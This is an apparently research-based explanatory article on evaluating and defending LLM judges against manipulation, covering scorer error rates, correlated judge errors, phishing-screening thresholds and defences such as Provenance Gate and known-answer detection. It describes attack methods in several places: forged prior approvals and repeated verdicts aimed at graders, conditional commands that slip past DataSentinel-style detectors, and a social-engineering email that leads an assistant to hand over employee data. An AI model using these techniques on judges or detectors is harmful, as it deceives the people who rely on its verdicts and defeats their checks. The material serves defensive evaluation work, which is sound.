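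If a scorer never reports a success, its results can't be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automatic quality check on an agent that takes food orders. The check marked none of 100 test conversations as failed, although people confirmed 23 defects in them. Its recall and false-positive rate were both zero, so the correction formula gives 0/0. The LLM judge behind the check had often described such defects in its notes, but the software that decided whether a conversation failed never used those notes. People therefore need to check the final recorded result, because an error may come from the surrounding software rather than the model.

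The most important condition for comparing attacks is that the judge's error rates are measured on the same kind of case they are used to correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result appeared statistically significant.

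Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful. For one judge, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. In the invented example, applying the 95% recall for the command to both attacks would lower persuasion's corrected rate from 31% to 19%.

### When the attack also sways the scorer

Recall is likely to be lower on arguments than on commands. Suppose the student's claim that the 3 applies only to x persuades the grader to raise the grade. A scoring model that reads the whole exchange and decides whether the new grade is fair has to assess the same claim. If it also accepts the claim, it will judge the grade to be earned and record a failed attack. When the attack is a command, the scoring model only has to detect that the grader followed it.

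Gao tested how easily text around an answer can change a scorer's verdict. Each of four additions put a harmless frame, such as an educational or fictional one, around the harmful content without changing it. Between 57% and 100% of the general models' correct flags were reversed by at least one addition. A single sentence of refusal before the harmful content reversed 39% to 88%. These ranges are rough because two of the three models had only 16 and 47 correct flags to test.

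The trained classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases, but an automated search with access to its parameters found meaningless endings that reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Two people also checked 80 of the altered answers and disagreed on five. In two of those five, the opening refusal had misled one of them.

The best protection is to keep the attack out of the scoring model's input. It helps to show the model only the extracted outcome, as *Beyond Instruction Override* did. A scorer for the mathematics experiment could receive the original solution, the correct answer and the grade, without the student's added argument. Keeping the attack out is harder when the output under test is written feedback, because the grader may repeat the argument in it.

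### Errors that the grader and scorer share

A scoring model can also miss a successful argument because it has the same weakness as the grader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same architecture in a second, larger collection. Some of the models also served as judges, and they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own family.

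A scorer from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Frontier models' errors were almost uncorrelated with those of small open-weight models (0.07), though the open-weight models were much less accurate.

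Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why switching families achieves so little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read the internal activity of open-weight models, and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If a grader and a scorer each accept 20% of misleading arguments, both would accept the same 4% of arguments if their errors were independent, 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% with a correlation of 0.36. In the study itself, pairing across families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with a different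 type of classifier the share rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate scorer can therefore matter more than choosing one from a different family.

A panel of scorers has the same problem. Hossain and colleagues estimated that ten open-weight judges provided only as much information as 3.5 independent judges would. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their scorers agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

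### When exact rules are better

Ordinary software can check a numerical grade, a ranking or an action in a log, and it isn't vulnerable to persuasion. An experiment that gives a grader five versions of each wrong solution and records a pass or fail needs no scoring model. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, uses software to check 10 types of attack that leave definite evidence, such as a tool call, and a model to score the 15 types that need interpretation.

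Even an exact scoring rule can miss successful attacks if it checks only part of the output. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, object that earlier tests of defences usually checked for the attacker's task only at the start of the output. When they retested one defence, SecAlign, and counted the task wherever it appeared, one kind of command succeeded 38% of the time and another 22%. In many cases the model did not follow the command at first but carried it out later in the same answer.

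A bug in a rule can also look like resistance. *Beyond Instruction Override* records a crashed check as false, which in most cases would count as a failed attack. Researchers should count crashes separately and fix them before calculating a success rate.

Rule-based scorers and model scorers can rank targets differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak study in which a rule-based scorer gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT scorer gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the safety ranking of the two models. A rule is the better choice when the attacker's goal is itself a recorded event. A rule that only looks for words that tend to accompany success needs checking against human labels as much as a model does.

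### Refusing the task or ignoring the attack

A grader that refuses to mark any submission containing an attack has an attack success rate of zero, but it leaves the teacher without grades for those submissions. A competent grader ignores the attack and gives the work the grade it deserves.

Suppose one grader receives 100 attacked solutions, grades 65 correctly, refuses to grade 30 and raises the grade on 5. Another grades 93 correctly and raises the grade on 7. The first has a lower attack success rate, 5% against 7%, but only because it refused 30 solutions. Among the 70 solutions it graded, the rate is also about 7%.

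Researchers should therefore record separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the grader completed its task. An agent can complete the user's task and also carry out the attack, so neither result can be inferred from the other. *INFUSE* (2026), another agent benchmark, reports attack success, refusal rate and task completion, and also measures task completion without attacks. For a grader, researchers can check for a general unwillingness to grade by measuring how often it refuses unaltered solutions and honest arguments. An attacker can also plant a command in a rival's work to make the grader refuse to score it.

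### A human-checked sample for each attack

People should label samples of both the outputs that the scoring model counted as successes and those it counted as failures. In the invented example, the scorer counts 200 of 1,000 arguments as successes, and about 186 of those are real. Checking only those 200 would make the scorer look accurate, with a precision of 93%, but would miss the other 124 or so successes among the 800 arguments it counted as failures.

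The labels then need weighting. If people label 100 outputs from each group, they will find about 93 successes among the flagged outputs and 15 or 16 among the rest. Pooling these gives a recall of about 86%, which is wrong, because the sample contains half of the flagged outputs but only an eighth of the others. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 186 successes caught and 124 missed, a recall of 60%. The same figures give the true success rate directly:

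$$0.20 \times 0.93 + 0.80 \times 0.155 \approx 0.31$$

The correction formula is most useful for later experiments with the same attack type, judge and scorer. Lee and colleagues show that it stays valid if the success rate changes, as long as recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

A scoring model isn't always worth using. Lee and colleagues' results imply that a scorer that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be more than about 85% accurate before its corrected estimate can be more precise than one from people labeling the same number of randomly chosen outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human preferences was accurate enough.

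A researcher comparing persuasion with injection could proceed as follows:

1. Define success before the experiment, use an exact rule wherever the outcome allows one, and fix the scoring model, its prompt and the text it will see.
2. For each attack type and each judge under test, draw random samples from the outputs scored as successes and from those scored as failures. When successes are rare or the scorer misses many, put most of the labels into the second group.
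3. Have two people label each output without seeing the scorer's verdict. Give them the correct answer, hide the attack text where possible, measure their agreement with kappa and settle disputes by a rule written in advance.
4. Weight the labels and calculate recall and the false-positive rate separately for arguments and commands, with confidence intervals. Label more outputs if either interval is too wide for the comparison.
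5. Report the observed and corrected success rates together, with intervals that include the uncertainty from the human sample. Resample whole solutions when calculating the interval for the gap, so that each solution's results under the two attacks stay together.
6. If recall is close to the false-positive rate for either attack, drop the correction and report the estimate from human labels alone.
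7. Draw a new sample whenever the attack method, the judge or the scoring model changes.

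## Using a judge that misses manipulation

Suppose a company has an LLM judge screen 10,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. The judge performs as GPT-6 Astra did when Li and colleagues tested it, with 64% recall and no false alarms on 100 legitimate emails. It will catch about 64 of the phishing emails and miss about 36. An email that passes will then have about a 0.4% chance of being phishing, down from 1% before screening.

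The number of false alarms is far less certain. By the $3/n$ approximation, a judge that raises no false alarms on 100 legitimate emails could still have a true false-positive rate near 3%. All the rates in this table are compatible with the test:

| True false-positive rate | False alarms among 9,900 legitimate emails | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 87% |
| 1% | 99 | 39% |
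| 3% | 297 | 18% |

If the false-alarm rate were 0%, the company could safely delete every flagged email. At 3%, it would delete 297 legitimate emails to stop 64 bad ones. It therefore needs to test more legitimate emails before deciding what to do with the flagged ones. If it tested about 3,000 and got no false alarms, the rate would probably be below 0.1%.

Those emails should come from the company's own mail, because some kinds of innocent text cause many more false alarms than others. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested several prompt injection detectors. One had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections.

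### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold catches more phishing and raises more false alarms. The next table assumes that the judge's current false-positive rate is 1% and that its scores follow normal curves of equal width, as in the earlier estimate of its $d'$.

| False-positive rate | Phishing caught | Phishing missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64 | 36 | 99 | 39% |
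| 5% | 85 | 15 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 92 | 8 | 990 | 9% |
| 20% | 97 | 3 | 1,980 | 5% |

Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% catches 21 more phishing emails and adds 396 false alarms, about 19 for each extra catch. Raising it from 10% to 20% catches five more and adds 990 false alarms, or 198 for each. If a person needs two minutes to clear a false alarm, the first increase adds about 13 hours of work and the second adds 33. A bank might accept even the larger workload, while 13 hours might be too much for a small shop.

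If the judge's score were a reliable probability $p$ that an email is phishing, the company could calculate the best threshold from the cost of a miss, $C_M$, and the cost of a false alarm, $C_F$. It should flag an email when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of about 1%. But the formula fails if the scores aren't calibrated, that is, if emails with a score of 1% are phishing much more or less often than 1% of the time.

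Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested several detectors on 47,611 texts, most of which contained injected commands. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 missed 17% of the attacks and flagged 13% of the innocent texts. On a separate set used for tuning, it missed no attacks at a threshold of about 0.05, but it flagged 98.6% of innocent texts. On the main set, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on only 1% of innocent texts, it caught 8.4% of the attacks.

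These results are much worse than the 95% to 98% recall that LLM judges achieved on injected commands in Li and colleagues' test. The choice of innocent texts probably explains much of the difference. Lan and colleagues took almost all of theirs from PIDS-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that imitate the structure of an attack. The low recall therefore reflects a hard test rather than ordinary traffic, but it shows that a few convincing lookalikes can greatly reduce recall when the limit on false alarms is strict.

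An LLM judge's stated confidence can also be too coarse for adjusting its false alarm rate. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a Qwen judge caught 73% of malicious sessions with a 7.3% false alarm rate. When the researchers limited that rate to 5%, the judge caught only 0.7%. Many sessions had the same confidence score, so any threshold that met the limit missed nearly all the attacks.

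Published figures can also overstate a detector's performance if its developers chose the threshold on the test set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes that a working system has to set its threshold in advance.

### Adding a second judge

The company could add another judge and flag an email if either judge flags it. Suppose the new judge also has a recall of 64%. If the two judges' misses are independent, both will miss about 13 of the 100 phishing emails. If they miss exactly the same emails, 36 will still get through.

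Real judges fall between these extremes. The three frontier judges tested by Hossain and colleagues all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If the misses of the company's two judges were as correlated as those models' errors (0.56), the two would miss about 26 of the same phishing emails. If the correlation were 0.07, the average between frontier and open-weight judges, they would miss about 15 of the same emails, provided the open-weight judge had the same recall. These correlations come from a different task, so they only indicate what the company might find.

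The new judge also adds false alarms. If both judges have a false-positive rate of 1% and never flag the same legitimate email, they will raise 198 false alarms in total. Under the assumptions behind the threshold table, the original judge could catch about 74 phishing emails with that many false alarms if its threshold were lowered. Two judges with a correlation of 0.56 would also catch about 74. Adding a judge with such similar misses could therefore double the cost per email and catch almost no more phishing than lowering the threshold would.

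Larger panels have the same problem. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84% and the panel's majority vote scored 78%.

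A panel can still outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. The panel outperformed every judge in it, even though the 21 were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

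Sending uncertain cases from a fast detector to a slower judge saves money only if the detector reliably identifies the uncertain cases. Lan and colleagues tested this with three fast detectors and GPT-5.5 as the judge. To miss only 1% of attacks, the detectors had to send more than 91.8% of all texts to the judge, and the combined systems still blocked 41% to 46% of innocent texts. The judge's very low threshold caused many of those false alarms.

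The company can check a candidate more directly by running it on the 36 phishing emails that the original judge missed. If it catches 20, the pair's recall is 84%. If it catches 4, recall is 68%, and the company should look for a different judge.

### Warning the judge

A warning is easy to add and can target misleading arguments. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models tried to argue each other out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers told the targeted models to check the message's logic and evidence, identify misleading or irrelevant statements and explain why these shouldn't affect the answer. With this warning, the models were less likely to accept the wrong answer, including some that had been easy to persuade.

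The evidence is limited because one small model from 2024, Llama 3 8B, wrote all the arguments in this test. On factual questions, the researchers also tested only wrong arguments against right answers, so a model that simply changed its answers less often would have done just as well. They acknowledge that the instruction can suppress useful changes of answer and that an adaptive persuader might get around it. In the mathematics grading experiment by Hwang and colleagues, a warning reduced the effect of some appeals but not others.

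Telling a judge to check the logic may also not be enough, because extra text can persuade even when it contains no reasoning. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a persuader that sent only its final message changed the other model's answer 46% of the time. Adding its reasoning raised the rate to 66%, adding meaningless padding of the same length raised it to 62%, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 71%. Limiting how much supporting text people can submit might therefore help, and it wouldn't depend on the judge following a warning.

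### Marking the untrusted text

Developers can also tell the judge which part of its input comes from an outsider. One way is to present that part as the result of a tool call, which models are supposed to treat as having no authority. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this with simulated tool calls in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*.

The researchers tested seven models on three tasks: marking mathematics answers right or wrong, scoring responses from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two responses. For each combination of model, task and prompt, other models searched for an effective attack over seven rounds of revision. The researchers ran 18 such searches per combination and tested the best attack from each on new questions. Many of the successful attacks on the mathematics grader combined injection with false claims by repeating the desired verdict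 and claiming that an earlier check had approved the answer.

Wrapping the text as a tool result raised the attack success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons, lowered it in one and made no clear difference in 30. The results were worst on the mathematics task, where the attacks worked on GPT-5.4 in 28% of cases when everything was in one message and in 60% when the answer was in a tool result. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn in training to treat tool results as a source of truth. This would make a forged approval more convincing inside a tool result.

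A written warning did better on GPT-5.4. When the grading instructions were in a separate system message, a warning cut the attack success rate from 43% to 2%. But when the answer was in a tool result, attacks succeeded in 63% of cases despite warnings. Across all models and tasks, warnings clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3, so developers should test a warning on their own judge.

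Most of the models ran with little or no reasoning. When the researchers replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4 mini set to medium reasoning, the success rate with tool wrapping fell from 97% to 27%. They didn't search for new attacks at that setting, so the true rate could be higher.

### Known-answer detection

A known-answer detector catches commands by checking whether a model obeys them. The developer tells a separate model to repeat a secret string and ignore everything after it, then adds the untrusted text. If the model returns anything other than the secret, the detector assumes that it followed a command in the text and flags the text. One version, DataSentinel, trains the detecting model to be especially easy to hijack, so that even weak commands change its output.

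This test can't detect an argument that contains no command. Suppose the text is the student's claim that the bracket in 3(x − 2) only groups the terms visually. The model has nothing to obey, so it repeats the secret and the detector passes the text. Making the model more obedient doesn't change this. The claim might still persuade the grader, but the detector doesn't have the model judge the mathematics.

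An adaptive attacker can also get commands past a detector. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes conditional commands that told the model to return the secret if it had been asked for one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The detector, which had been asked for a secret, would return it, while the main model would carry out the task. Detection rates fell as low as 1.5%, and the attacker's task succeeded up to 88% of the time. The attack worked particularly well against detectors like DataSentinel, because they are trained to follow injected commands and so also follow the conditional one.

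### Asking again without the outside text

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence, the Provenance Gate, for decisions based on a trusted record and later comments, such as a support ticket and its replies. It doesn't try to recognise bad arguments, but the software must be able to tell which sources have authority to change the facts.

The gate works in three steps:

1. The model decides the case with all the comments included.
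2. The software removes the comments from unauthorised sources and gets the model's decision on what remains.
3. The gate returns the decision made without those comments. If the two decisions differ, it also reports an attempt to influence the model.

The gate needs at most one extra query. It checks the decision even when the comments seem to have changed nothing, because an outside comment could cancel out a legitimate update that arrived at the same time. It also has the model check whether an authorised entry tries to change the decision rule rather than the facts, and if so, it can send the case to a person.

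The researchers compared the gate with other defences using 75 arguments that added no facts but had changed correct decisions by Jev. They then repeated the search for arguments with most of the other defences in place.

| Defence | Known attacks blocked | Fall in successful attacks after a new search |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to disregard the comments | 55% | 30% |
| Putting markers around the comments | 57% | 30% |
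| Replacing every space in the comments with a marker | 49% | 24% |
| Repeating the question after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Sending low-confidence decisions to a person | 64% | 38% |
| Provenance Gate | 100% | – |

The new searches covered about 60 cases each, too few to rank the first five defences. They show that testing a defence only on old attacks can make it look more effective than it is. The gate's 100% follows from its design, since comments that the model never sees can't influence the final decision. This guarantee holds only if the source labels are correct and the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

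In a separate test with legitimate updates, the gate kept all of Jev's correct changes but wrongly held back 45.5% of those made by the smallest of the other models. The gate also ignores an outside comment that points out a real mistake, unless an authorised person checks the comment and passes it on.

This limits its use for grading, because the student writes both the solution and any misleading argument. A teacher could have the judge grade the working with and without an added explanation, then review the solutions whose grades differ. Removing the explanation every time would penalise students with good reasons for an unusual method. The idea is easier to apply to emails, because the company can replace any field in which an email claims to have passed a security check with results from its own servers. That would address the forged approvals that misled the GPT judges.

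Wang and colleagues also suggest stating the decision criteria more precisely. Comments that reinterpreted the criterion accounted for 62% of the attacks that succeeded with only one comment. The attacks also worked much better on questions that required an overall judgment of a long story than on yes/no questions about a passage. A rubric that lists exactly which errors lose marks should leave less room for argument, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

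### Limiting what a wrong verdict can do

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues against relying on input filters. The company reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. One example from 2025 looked like a routine email about staff restructuring and claimed the recipient's AI assistant had authority to retrieve and submit employee data. In testing with one user request, it worked 50% of the time.

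OpenAI says filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because spotting them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It recommends designing systems so that a deceived model can do little damage. It compares the model to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds because the worker will sometimes believe a false story. One safeguard in ChatGPT detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

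The results on phishing and sales talk support OpenAI's account of why filters fail, although the company gives no general failure rates. Its remedy suits agents well because software can stop a data transfer regardless of why the model attempted it. But a judge's only output may be a verdict, and software would need the correct verdict to block an undeserved pass.

The developer can limit what happens on the basis of the verdict alone. For example, a judge's approval could send a research paper to a human editor instead of straight to publication, and a grade could stay provisional until a teacher confirms it. People should review a verdict before it has consequences that are hard to reverse. They should read the text before the judge's explanation, because the explanation may repeat the misleading argument.

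Appeals can correct false alarms, but they are unlikely to correct missed manipulation. A student who loses marks to a false alarm has a reason to appeal, and should be able to, because at 18% precision more than four in five accusations would be wrong. A student whose misleading argument earned two extra marks won't complain. Competing applicants or sellers may lose out when manipulation succeeds, but they rarely see the text that caused it.

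To find undeserved passes, reviewers therefore have to check texts that nobody has flagged or appealed. In the email example, a random check of 500 passed emails would find about two of the 36 missed phishing emails, with a 16% chance of finding none. That is too few to protect the recipients, but regular checks would gradually show whether the miss rate is rising. Reviewers could use the rest of their time to check messages where a mistake would be most expensive, such as requests to change a supplier's bank details.

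Limiting the number of attempts should also help, unless the attacker can practise on another copy of the same model. Hiding the judge's scores may not help. In Li and colleagues' adaptive search on harmful requests, seeing GPT-6 Astra's probabilities as well as its decisions didn't help the attacker get more requests through, though a test of 50 requests could have missed a small advantage.
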